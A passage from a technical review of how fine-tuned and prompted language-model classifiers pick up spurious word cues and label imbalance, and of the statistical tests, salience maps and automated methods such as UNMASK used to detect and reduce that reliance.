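| 0.3% | 69.9% | 33.4% |
| 1% | 76.8% | 3.6% |

At 1%, the models misclassify almost every negative review that names the Good actor. The average at 0.1% combines two models that lost about 15 points with two that lost less than one, although the smoothed odds for a name in 24 reviews are still 25 to 1. Fine-tuned GPT-2 therefore seems to react less to a rare cue than naive Bayes would. At 0.3%, the loss on negative reviews still varied, from 24 points with Morgan Freeman as the Good actor to 51 with Meryl Streep. Four models are too few to tell whether the names or the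 randomness of training caused the difference.

Eshuijs and colleagues also varied the *purity* of the cue, which is the share of a name's training reviews that have its usual label. When each name appeared in 0.1% of reviews and purity was 80%, a name that conflicted with the review's label still lowered accuracy by 4 points. If the classes are the same size, a name with that purity is four times as common in one class as in the other, so a word can become a shortcut even when it appears in both classes.

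### Where the name acts inside GPT-2

GPT-2 is a stack of layers. Each layer has *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to later positions, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the information at a single position. The classifier predicts the label from the information at the last position.

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching to find which parts of the model carry the name's influence. They ran the model on a positive review with the Bad actor, then on the same review with a random name of the same length and gender, and stored every component's output. Then they repeated the first run but replaced one component's output with its output from the second run. If the model's preference for "A" over "B" changes, that component carries some of the name's influence.

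Three attention heads in the last two layers had the largest direct effect. The feed-forward layers had almost no direct effect, but the first one had an indirect effect through what the late heads copied. Probably, an early layer attaches features to the name, and the late heads then copy those features to the last position, where they favour one label.

To check this, Eshuijs and colleagues ran reviews with a random name but inserted the Bad actor's activations along this one route. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews actually contained the Bad actor's name, so the route accounts for 57% of the drop. Switching off the label-favouring heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a conflicting name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy with the original names by less than one point. Some of the effect remained, since accuracy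 on negative reviews was still 62% with the Good actor, against 73% with the original actor.

Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a premature decision that bypasses the context. That seems partly right, because each position in GPT-2 has access only to the words before it, so the features stored at the name can't depend on the words after it. But the heads copy those features at the last position, where evidence from the whole review is also available. The name therefore seems to act more like one term in a sum, as in logistic regression, than like an early decision. The location also isn't universal, since more components contributed when the names were rarer.

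### Synonyms, styles and concepts

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, had earlier tested a wider range of cues than a single planted name, using Yelp reviews with one to five stars. Their simplest cue was the word "honestly", which they inserted in every five-star review, 75% of four-star reviews, and so on down to none of the one-star reviews. Other cues were a random choice from 15 synonyms of "honestly", a sentence naming a country or a city, and a rewrite of the review in a particular style. They tested each fine-tuned model on reviews with the same pattern and on reviews with the pattern reversed. The classes were equal in size, with 1,900 training reviews per rating (about half that for the styles).

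The table shows how far macro F1 fell from the matching test to the reversed one:

| Planted cue | BERT | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Honestly" | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Synonyms of "honestly" | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Country or city | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Formal or casual style | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Shakespeare or Hemingway style | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

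The countries and cities in the test reviews did not appear in the training reviews, so BERT had learned the category rather than a list of names. The Llama models mostly did better than BERT, but their results did not improve steadily with size, and the largest model had the worst result in the table. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned all of BERT's weights but only a small set of added weights in the Llama models, so comparing them with BERT does not isolate the effect of size.

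They also weakened the cue by multiplying every insertion rate by 0.8 or 0.6. BERT's loss from the reversed "honestly" pattern shrank from 0.31 to 0.08 and then to 0.02, although the word remained four times as common in five-star as in two-star reviews. At full strength, every five-star training review contains "honestly", so its absence is strong evidence against five stars. At 0.8, a fifth of those reviews lack the word, which makes its absence much weaker evidence. Most of the loss at full strength therefore probably came from the word's absence rather than its presence.

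Classifiers can also rely on a concept that many different words express. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, looked at reviews that mention a concept such as food or music in any wording. Their measure takes the accuracy on positive texts that mention the concept minus the accuracy on positive texts that don't, then subtracts the same difference for negative texts. Zero means no bias, and a positive value means that mentioning the concept goes with more positive predictions. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored 12.1 points for music in film reviews and 11.6 for style in shoe reviews after fine-tuning on the original data. In the original sentiment datasets, positive labels predominated for 10 of the 12 concepts.

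One experiment strengthened a cue by deleting every text that mentioned the concept and had the less common label. The bias for food in restaurant reviews rose from −0.7 to 14.9. Deleting texts from one class also changes the class proportions, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the cue. Comparing texts with the same label removes much of the effect of the changed proportions.

Masking the ten words most associated with each concept reduced the average size of the bias across eight concepts only slightly, from 4.9 to 4.4 points, and for colour in shoe reviews the bias rose. A model can evidently respond to a topic through many words at once, so a short list of suspicious words won't cover them all.

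The same study also tested GPT-3.5 with eight labelled examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Examples that tied a concept to one label usually increased the bias, but accuracy on texts with the concept fell by only 0.4 points on average, compared with 5.1 points for DistilBERT when its training data were skewed. However, even with balanced examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 had a bias of 11.6 for style, the same as the fine-tuned DistilBERT. GPT-3.5 may have learned to link style with a label in pretraining. Alternatively, negative reviews that discuss style may be harder to classify, in which case the measure overstates reliance on the concept.

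### Does it help to model the whole text?

Most of these classifiers are *discriminative*, which means they estimate the probability of each label given the text. A *generative* classifier, such as naive Bayes, estimates the probability of the text given each label. Kasa, Raavi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative vs Discriminative?*, found the opposite of what some researchers have argued, namely that generative classifiers avoid shortcuts because they have to account for the whole text.

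They began with artificial numeric data in two equal classes. One feature reflected the label, and a spurious feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. They compared two networks of nearly equal size (17,410 and 18,440 parameters), a discriminative one that modelled the label and a generative one that modelled the data. The generative network had lower worst-group accuracy at every amount of training data. They argue that a generative model has to represent every regularity within a class, including the spurious one, while a discriminative model can ignore whatever it doesn't need.

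For text, they rewrote short film reviews in Gen Z slang or mock-Shakespearean English and tied slang to positive reviews at strengths from 50/50 (no link) to 90/10. They give no class counts for these data. At 90/10, worst-group accuracy was about 0.27 for BERT and close to zero for a generative GPT-2. They report overall accuracy of about 0.90 for both, which can't come from the same test if it mixed styles and labels evenly, because zero accuracy on a quarter of the test would cap overall accuracy at 0.75. They also report that GPT-2 did worse than BERT at every strength, including 50/50, where there is no cue to exploit, so part of the gap must have another cause.

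In their last test, Kasa and colleagues used CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not, with groups defined by the label and the identities a comment mentions. The classes are very unequal in size. The smallest generative model had an accuracy of 0.886, a weighted F1 of 0.833 and a worst-group accuracy of 0.000, which they call a complete failure on the hardest group. A classifier that always answers "not toxic" would get exactly these scores if 88.6% of comments were not toxic (an imbalance ratio of 7.8), so the zero is not evidence of a shortcut.

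The larger models are more informative. These are their worst-group accuracies:

| | 30 million parameters | 120 million parameters | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.433 | 0.422 | 0.448 |
| GPT-2, label before the text (generative) | 0.271 | 0.367 | 0.328 |
| GPT-2, label after the text | 0.529 | 0.540 | 0.406 |

The two GPT-2 rows are the fairest comparison because they use the same architecture. Placing the label after the text, so that the model predicts it in one step, works better at all three sizes. This is decent evidence that generative classifiers have no special protection. It isn't clear how much of the difference comes from identity words, because toxic comments are rare whichever group they mention, and that imbalance alone could lower accuracy on them.

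### Label proportions that carry over to other tasks

Fine-tuning can also teach a model how common each label is, which might affect its predictions on a new task. Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on product reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, 81% of them positive. They then fine-tuned a second model on a version of the data with the negative share raised to 50%, and tested both models on other datasets with two equal-sized classes.

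On film reviews, the model trained on the original, imbalanced data reached 77.2% accuracy and the rebalanced one only 57.8%. Both labelled too many film reviews negative, the rebalanced one more so. Training on a larger share of negative examples thus led to more negative answers, as one would expect if label proportions carry over. Label proportions alone don't explain the first model's errors, however, because its mostly positive training data should have made it too positive. Krishna and colleagues suggest that text length also affects the predictions. Negative Flipkart reviews are longer than positive ones, so both models may classify long film reviews as negative.

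On toxicity detection, the paper reports that rebalancing raised accuracy from 39.1% to 50.1%. But another of its tables gives the imbalanced model 49.1%, which would leave almost no difference, and guessing achieves 50%. The film reviews are the only real evidence here, and they suggest that label proportions do transfer but that other properties of the training data can outweigh them.

### Labels inside the prompt

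A large language model can classify text without fine-tuning. The user writes a prompt with a few labelled examples followed by the new text, and takes the label that has the highest probability of coming next. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) separates two sources of bias in this set-up. One is the prompt, since models favour the most frequent label among the examples (*majority-label bias*) and the labels nearest the end. The other is the model itself, which favours label words that were common in pretraining.

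*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows that majority-label bias can go far beyond following the base rate, which is sensible if the examples are a fair sample. The main task was to label short descriptions such as "barks, fetches sticks" as dog or cat, with eight examples in the prompt. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on dog descriptions was 86% with balanced examples, 42% when seven of the eight were cats, and 0% when all eight were cats. Across six models of up to 8 billion parameters, accuracy never exceeded 12% when all eight examples were of the wrong animal.

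The last step, from seven to eight, increases the imbalance but also removes the word "dog" from the examples. When Liu labelled the examples with assorted nonsense words, the models put 42–67% of the probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". They seem to treat the labels in the examples as the full list of allowed answers. The 42% result is the better guide to ordinary imbalance, but it scores only the dog descriptions, so it leaves out any gain on cats.

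Liu also checked which answer each layer of Llama 3.2 1B favoured. The middle layers favoured the correct animal almost every time, but the last few reversed this preference. As with the actors' names in GPT-2, late layers overrode the information needed for the right answer. Most of these were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Using the chat format with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct reduced the gap between balanced and one-sided examples to 18 points, though the benefit varied between model families.

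This problem also matters when a language model grades other models. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varies the balance of "yes" and "no" examples given to a fixed Llama 3.1 8B grader and finds that the resulting bias is directional, not symmetric.

A common remedy is to measure the model's preference when there is nothing to classify and divide it out:

calibrated score = P(label | prompt, text) / P(label | prompt, empty text)

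This plays the same role for a prompted model as replacing the base-rate odds in Bayes' rule. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) adds a correction for labels of several tokens. A model multiplies the tokens' probabilities, which gives long labels lower scores. For example, three tokens at 0.5 each give 0.125. The correction uses the geometric mean instead, which is 0.5. With five examples per prompt, spread as evenly over the classes as possible, the combined method raised Llama 3.1 8B's average macro F1 on eight datasets from 54.2 to 63.5. Llama 3.1 70B also improved, so size alone hadn't removed the bias. On the two datasets with only four or five labels, the correction lowered the 8B model's scores, which suggests that it helps mainly when the prompt leaves many labels out.

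Longer prompts can still have imbalanced labels. *Decoupled Predictive Decision Making* (2026) tests models on judging whether reasoning steps are correct, with 128 to 1,024 past examples, of which 66% to 95% are "correct". It scores models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. A separate predictor that uses Qwen3.5 27B to encode the steps reaches 92.6%, close to its ordinary accuracy of 94.4%. Evidently, a system can avoid neglecting the rare label even when its examples are heavily imbalanced.

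### One gender word in a medical prompt

Experiments with planted cues show what models can learn, but not how often they use cues that occur naturally. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) tested one such cue, the patient's gender. They asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases, then asked again after changing only a single word for the patient's gender. They chose diseases for which gender has no diagnostic relevance, so the answer should stay the same. It changed in 9.7% of cases for the least affected disease, 35.1% for diabetes and 53.5% for hypertension, the most affected. If the model had answered by coin flip, its answers would have changed about 50% of the time.

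The paper does not give the proportion of patients with each disease. If many hypertension cases were close to the model's decision boundary, a small effect from the gender word would be enough to change the predictions, so a high rate of change needn't mean that the word has a large effect. Such changes are still a serious failure for a medical classifier. Telling the model to rely only on clinical findings left it with 126 fewer correct answers overall.

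Sakib and colleagues had to suspect that gender was a cue before they could test for it, whereas methods such as *UNMASK* (2026) aim to find cues without being told what to look for. Sakib and colleagues' models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, as did the largest in Liu's experiments. The strongest current systems are much larger, so these results don't show how often they make the same errors.

### Cue strength and class imbalance together

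None of these experiments varies cue strength and class imbalance independently in the same data. Eshuijs and colleagues varied how often a name occurred but kept the classes equal, while Liu varied the label proportions but planted no word cue. The emotion data in the Shortcut Maze study may be a partial exception, since the classes appear unequal given BERT's accuracy of 0.91 and macro F1 of 0.83. Reversing "honestly" lowered macro F1 by 0.48 on the emotion data, more than on Yelp, but the two datasets differ in too many other ways to attribute the larger drop to imbalance.

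Experiments with equal classes cannot show whether a model links a word to its most frequent label or to the label it is evidence for, because with equal classes these are the same label. They can differ in HopeEDI, which has an imbalance ratio of 10.6. Suppose 80% of the comments containing a certain name are non-hope. The name's likelihood ratio for hope is 0.25 × 10.6 = 2.6, so it is evidence for hope and raises the chance of hope from 8.6% to 20%. A model that linked the name to its most frequent label would wrongly treat it as evidence against hope.

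It is also unknown whether cues for the two classes are equally easy to learn. The arithmetic of logistic regression suggests that cues for the minority class, hope, are easier. Once the bias term reflects the base rate, each hope comment has a larger effect on the weights of its words than each non-hope comment. A name planted in 72 hope comments would get a total gradient of about 66 on its weight, compared with about 6 if it were planted in 72 non-hope comments. If fine-tuned language models behave similarly, a few dozen accidental repetitions in the minority class could create a shortcut that would take hundreds in the majority class. Repeating the actor experiment with ten times as many negative reviews as positive ones would test this.

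## How can you tell whether a classifier relies on a word?

Counting how often a word appears with each label in the data shows whether it occurs with one label more often than chance would explain. To find out whether the trained model's predictions depend on the word, you have to run the model, usually on altered texts.

### Measuring a cue in the data

Suppose a word occurs in 200 of HopeEDI's 22,740 training comments, and 40 of the 200 are hope comments. The *odds ratio* divides the odds of hope among comments with the word by the odds among comments without it:

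(40 / 160) / (1,922 / 20,618) = 0.25 / 0.093 = 2.7

For an uncommon word, this is almost the same as the likelihood ratio, which is 2.6 here. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) compares the share of hope among the word's comments with the base rate:

PMI = ln(0.20 / 0.086) = 0.84

A PMI of zero means no association. Neither measure takes account of how much data there is. A word that occurs once, in a hope comment, has the highest possible PMI for hope, 2.45, even though a word with no bearing on the label would do this 8.6% of the time. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, point out that a strict ranking by PMI puts such words at the top, so researchers who use it add an arbitrary minimum count. They propose a z-score instead:

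z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

Here n is the number of texts with the word, p̂ is the share of them with the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carries no information. The z-score depends heavily on p₀. If p₀ is the base rate of 0.086, the example word has a z-score of +5.7 and looks like a hope cue, but if p₀ is 0.5, its z-score is −8.5 and it looks like a non-hope cue.

Gardner and colleagues set p₀ to one divided by the number of labels because they regard every single-word cue as spurious, even "amazing" in a film review. Their main example is SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs whose three labels are about equally common, so one third is also the base rate. In HopeEDI the base rate differs from 50%, so a comparison with 50% mostly measures the class imbalance.

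The size of the problem depends on the threshold for a significant z-score. With 35,666 words to test, some will have large scores by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate, say 1%, by the number of tests, which puts the threshold at about 5.0. If p₀ is 0.5, a word with no bearing on the label then needs to occur in only 37 comments to be flagged as a non-hope cue.

Imbalanced data therefore need the base rate as p₀. Fang, Do and colleagues (2023), in *CKBP v2*, did this for a collection of everyday-knowledge statements, about 22% of them plausible. These are the measures for four invented HopeEDI words:

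| Comments with the word | Of these, hope | Odds ratio | PMI | z against 8.6% | z against 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 2.7 | 0.84 | +5.7 | −8.5 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite | 2.45 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 | −26.2 |
| 5,000 | 600 | 1.6 | 0.33 | +8.5 | −53.7 |

The word in the last row is a weaker cue than the one in the first but has a higher z-score, because a z-score measures how certain an association is rather than how strong. Gardner and colleagues show how a tiny bias becomes significant. If people collecting a balanced dataset discard 10% of the texts that pair some word with one label, the other label's share among texts with that word rises from 50% to 1 / (2 − 0.1) = 52.6%. The word's z-score then passes a threshold of 5.0 once the word occurs in about 9,000 texts. Larger collections will therefore have more significant words even if the people who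 built them were no more biased.

The z-score also assumes a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the base rate is low. Under that assumption, a score of 5.7 corresponds to a chance of about 5 in a billion, but the exact chance of getting 40 or more hope comments out of 200 is about 5 in 10 million, which narrowly misses the corrected 1% threshold. Safer options for rare labels are Fisher's exact test, which computes the chance directly from the counts, and a permutation test, which shuffles the labels many times.

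### What a classifier can do with words alone

Testing words one at a time doesn't show how well they predict the label together. A simple check is to train a bag-of-words classifier on the dataset. If it does well on a task that should require more than knowing which words appear, the dataset contains word cues that a larger model could use too.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, ran this check on AttriWiki, a dataset they built from Wikipedia passages to study whether a language model takes an answer from its prompt or from memory. If the model could already produce a name from memory, they removed it from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in for the model to read. Their main classifiers then had to use the model's internal activations to tell the two cases apart.

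The design is risky because models know more about famous subjects, and passages on famous subjects may use different words. A logistic regression on word counts, without access to the activations, reached a macro F1 of about 0.65 to 0.67, where guessing gives roughly 0.5. Terms such as "born in" and "towns" were more common in passages with unknown names, and countries and nationalities in those with known names. A second text-only classifier, which used a pretrained model's representations, did about as well.

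The classifiers that used activations reached up to 0.96, so word cues can't account for most of their success, though they may account for part of it. The baseline estimates what words alone can achieve, but it doesn't show whether a larger model uses them.

A high score isn't always a sign of spurious cues, either. Chakravarthi's logistic regression on HopeEDI clearly beat the classifier that always answers "non-hope", but some of the words that helped it are probably genuine signs of hope. In AttriWiki, by contrast, no ordinary word should determine where an answer came from, so any score clearly above chance is a sign of unwanted cues.

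### Looking inside one prediction

The simplest experiment is to give a trained model a word on its own. Gardner and colleagues tried this with ALBERT, a relative of BERT, after fine-tuning it on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z-scores to the 50 with the lowest. The label's probability was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-scoring words, which included ordinary ones such as "for" and "to". On RTE, a similar but much smaller dataset, the difference for a related model was only 2 points. One-word inputs are unlike the training data, though, so the model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

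A *salience map* scores each word in a real text by its contribution to the prediction. LIME, which produced the figures for "This world needs love", makes many copies of the text with random words hidden and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words are visible, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each word's score is its weight in that linear model.

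Other maps use gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each number in the classifier's representation of a word changed slightly. The length of this gradient can serve as the word's score. "Gradient times input" multiplies the gradient by the numbers in the word's representation and adds up the results. *Integrated gradients* averages the gradient over many steps between a blank text and the real one before multiplying.

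These methods often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which BERT classifies a film review that mentions "eastwood". The gradient length ranks the name as the most important word, LIME and gradient times input rank it lowest, and integrated gradients puts it in the middle. A developer who suspected that the model relied on actors' names could find evidence for or against this, depending on the method.

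One way to judge an attribution map is to delete its top-ranked words and measure how much the predicted score falls. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes this check and the reverse, which keeps only the top-ranked words. Neither is conclusive, because text with words missing is unusual input and the prediction might change for that reason.

Deletion also understates a word's role when another word is enough for the same prediction. Suppose two words each add 3 to the sum z in a logistic regression, and everything else adds zero. Together they give a probability of 0.998. Deleting one lowers the probability only to 0.953, although that word alone raises it from 0.5 to 0.953. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) notes the same weakness in tests that insert one word at a time.

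### Testing salience maps with planted cues

Bastings and colleagues avoided these problems by planting cues, so that they knew which words the model had to be using. They added artificial tokens to copies of some training texts and set each label according to the token, which made the dataset 20% larger. Before scoring any maps, they used test texts where the planted token determined the label to check that the model trained with planted cues got nearly all of them right (at least 99.7%) and that a model trained on the original data did no better than chance (50%). These results show that the first model uses the planted tokens and that nothing else in the texts would have helped.

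They planted three kinds of cue: a single token, a token that counts only if another token is present, and a pair whose order determines the label. They then measured *precision*, here the share of the map's top-ranked words that were planted (the top one for a single token, the top two for pairs). The table gives the lowest and highest precision over three datasets for BERT:

| Map | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
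|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| Integrated gradients, best version | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |

The simplest method did best only when it used the gradient's length. Using the average of the gradient's numbers instead lowered precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The ranking also changed with the model. On an LSTM, an older type of neural network, gradient times input found every single-token cue, while gradient length had a precision of only about 0.5 on most of the two-token cues. A map that works on one model may therefore not work on another, so people should test it by planting a cue in their own model before relying on it.

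Real cues are weaker than tokens that always determine the label. Eshuijs and colleagues planted actors' names, which are closer to real cues, and also used them to test attribution maps. They scored 1,000 positive reviews twice, once with the "Bad" actor's name and once with a random name, and measured how well the scores separated the two versions. LIME did better than integrated gradients. Their own method did about as well as LIME on one measure and better on another. It finds the attention heads that push the prediction most towards a label and traces their output back to the words they attend to, which takes one run of the model instead of LIME's 3,000. It can mislead if the model has gathered information from a whole sentence at the final full stop, because the method then attributes the prediction to the full stop.

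Even a perfectly accurate saliency map covers only one text, and it could give equally high scores to the genuine cue "masterpiece" and the spurious cue "Spielberg".

### Finding cues automatically

With maps and planted cues, someone still has to choose which words to suspect. In *UNMASK* (August 2026), Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava automate that choice and then test whether the model uses each cue. They test mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The procedure has five steps.

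GPT-4o reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation". It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code. For MNLI, this produced 625 patterns, and 172 remained after removing duplicates and patterns with faulty code.

The program runs every pattern on 5,000 texts, with equal numbers per label. It applies Fisher's exact test to 70% of them and keeps patterns that are significant after correcting for the number of tests and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It then repeats the test on the other 30%. From the patterns that pass both times, it picks ten that are strong, common and not too similar. With two labels, sampling fewer texts from one class doesn't systematically change the odds ratio, so this step also works for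 imbalanced data. A balanced sample from HopeEDI could contain at most 3,924 comments.

**Comparing error rates.** The program selects texts that contain the pattern but don't have the label that usually goes with it. If the model relies on the pattern, it should wrongly predict that label more often on these texts than on texts without the pattern. All ten MNLI patterns passed this test, but the two sets of texts could also differ in other ways.

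GPT-4o rewrites each text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, editing as little as possible to rule out other differences. The code checks that the pattern is gone. Qwen3-32B then labels the new text without access to the original label, and the program rejects the edit if the two labels differ.

**Measuring the paired change.** For each pair of texts, the program calculates how much the model's probability for the pattern's usual label changes from the original to the edited version. Ravuru and Srivastava count the model as using a pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and a paired test gives p < 0.01. Comparing each text with its own edited version cancels out differences in topic or difficulty between texts.

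### Results on sentence pairs and film reviews

BERT used nine of the ten MNLI patterns, and RoBERTa, a model of similar design with more pretraining, used six. The results were the same in three training runs of each model. The table shows six of the patterns, with the average change in percentage points:

| Pattern | Usual label | Odds ratio | Change after edit | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
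| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation in second sentence | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
| "There" or "is", then "no" or "none" | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes ("all", "nothing") | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every", then "never" or "no" | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

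The pattern with the highest odds ratio is the one that neither model was found to use. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it, which is true in general, but this row is poor evidence for it. The pattern's average change of −7.4 points is nearly as large as the −7.9 for negation, which passed the test easily with 421 pairs. The failed pattern had only 27 pairs, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The difference between the two models is better supported, because RoBERTa's average changes were below 3 points on the three patterns that only BERT used.

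The procedure found ten patterns in each of two film review datasets. Nearly all were lists of sentiment words such as "superb" or "awful", and the average odds ratios were about 5. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test. The tests found no evidence that BERT used any of them, and its predictions changed by less than 1 point on average. Retraining on these patterns anyway left accuracy on IMDB reviews almost unchanged, at 91.9% compared with 92.1% without retraining.

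BERT probably does use words like "awful", and the result is consistent with that. An edit has to keep the review negative, so GPT-4o must express the same opinion in another way. If the prediction stays the same, BERT can recognise a negative review without that word, but it may still have used the word when it was there. The IMDB reviews also average 231 words, so most of them probably contain other signs of the reviewer's opinion.

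### Results on toxic comments

On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained words for religious, ethnic or sexual identities. They covered six of the dataset's eight labelled identities (all but male and female), although the program had no access to those labels. Other patterns included insults, interjections and frequent use of "you". Both models appeared to use all ten patterns, since the probability of "toxic" fell by 24 to 67 points after the edits.

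Ravuru and Srivastava accept that these drops are upper limits for each pattern, because GPT-4o removed all the patterns in a comment together. A drop credited to a religious word may therefore partly come from deleting an insult. When they removed one pattern at a time, for BERT the interjections no longer passed. The largest drop came from insults such as "idiot", which most people would call a genuine sign of toxicity. The procedure can show that a model depends on a pattern, but people still have to judge whether the pattern is spurious.

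They then used the patterns to retrain the models. Each pattern splits the training texts into groups by label and by whether the pattern is present, and equal samples from these groups form a new training set. Retraining only the last layer of the network gave these results on CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy covers 16 combinations of label and identity:

| Model and groups used | Worst-group accuracy |
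|---|---|
| BERT, no retraining | 59.0% |
| BERT, groups from the ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% |
| BERT, groups from PMI words that also passed the statistical tests | 68.2% |
| BERT, groups from *UNMASK* | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa, no retraining | 55.7% |
| RoBERTa, groups from *UNMASK* | 72.1% |

Earlier work with groups labelled by hand had reached 70.1%, so the automatic groups seem about as good. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. The ten PMI words were all insults, which explains why they helped less with identities. But with another retraining method, the PMI words did better than the patterns, reaching 69.3% against 66.0%.

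The editing step contributed little to these gains. BERT scored 70.7% with all ten patterns and 71.8% without the one that failed the stricter test, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding good patterns.

For the models trained on MNLI, the best retraining method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6% on HANS, a test set where shared words are a misleading cue. BERT improved most on pairs where the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it. Its accuracy on these pairs rose from 9.5% to 55.5%, though this score varied widely between runs.

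The method can't detect reliance on class imbalance, which is a problem for data like HopeEDI. Every pattern it tests has to be true or false of a single text, so a classifier that labels everything "non-hope" would pass every test in *UNMASK* without using any pattern.

### Why a cue may go unused

A model may ignore a strong cue for several reasons. The word may predict the label only because it tends to occur near a better cue. If "soundtrack" occurs mostly in reviews that also contain "excellent", it has a high odds ratio but adds no information beyond "excellent", so training gives it little weight. The word may also be too rare to affect fine-tuning much, as with the actors' names that appeared in only a few reviews. Finally, a pretrained model may already represent the context well enough to classify those texts correctly without the word, which may be why RoBERTa ignored three patterns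 that BERT used.

### When an edit changes more than the cue

Editing a word can also give a misleading result if the edit changes the correct label. A reviewer checked 100 of the accepted edits in *UNMASK* and found that 94 kept the correct label. Some of the failures were subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which weakens a contradiction. The model's probability for "contradiction" should fall after such an edit, but the test would count that drop as reliance on a cue.

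The test can also understate a model's reliance on a cue, because an edit may leave the cue in place. In the paper's worked example, the original sentence says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version says that they "cannot" use it because the style is "unknown". The code counts the negation as removed because its list includes "can't" and "not" but omits "cannot". If the model reacts to negation in general, the edited sentence still contains the cue.

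*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) checks for side effects more directly. A language model labels every relevant property of a text before and after an edit, and the method rejects edits that change too many properties besides the intended one. For example, an edit meant to change a papaya from soft to firm should leave it bright orange.

Some side effects of an edit are legitimate, such as a change to "works full time" when a patient's age goes from 40 to 80. *LIBERTy* (2026) therefore compares several instructions for the model that writes the edits. One tells it to keep everything else the same. Another tells it to keep only the properties that influence the edited one and let the properties that depend on it change.

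Deleting a cue can fail to show whether a model relies on it, because the model may infer the cue from the rest of the text. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) gives the example of removing a person's race but leaving a name that suggests it. Replacing the stated race with another is less prone to this problem, since the model may use the stated race instead of guessing. Sakib and colleagues' medical test has the same advantage because it swapped the word for the patient's gender.

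Edited texts are riskier as training data than as tests, because the edits can introduce cues of their own. Gardner and colleagues proved, under simplified assumptions, that editing biased data removes the link between words and labels only if the edits flip the correct label about half the time for each changed word. The only exception is changing every word, which is impractical. They also compared two existing sets of edits made by people. In BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the edits flipped the answer 43% of the time for the median word, and almost no word remained a significant cue in the edited texts. In IMDB, the edits always flipped the sentiment, and the edited reviews had about as many word cues as the originals.

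## Does balancing the classes or the words remove the bias?

Balancing the classes removes the bias toward the more common class but leaves the word cues as strong as they were. Balancing the words weakens the cues in the training data, but in the main experiment on this, most of the retrained models still did better on texts where a word appeared with its usual label.

### Equal classes, unchanged cues

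*Undersampling* discards random majority examples until the classes are the same size. In HopeEDI, that leaves 1,962 of the 20,778 non-hope comments. *Oversampling* keeps all the comments but draws each hope comment 10.6 times as often. *Class weights* leave the sampling unchanged and multiply the loss (the error that training minimizes) on each hope comment by 10.6. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) points out that class weights and oversampling have the same effect on average.

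Consider again an invented word that occurs in 40 hope comments and 160 non-hope comments:

| | Original data | Oversampling | Undersampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hope comments | 1,962 | 20,778 | 1,962 |
| Non-hope comments | 20,778 | 20,778 | 1,962 |
| Base rate of hope | 8.6% | 50% | 50% |
| Hope comments with the word | 40 | 424 | 40 |
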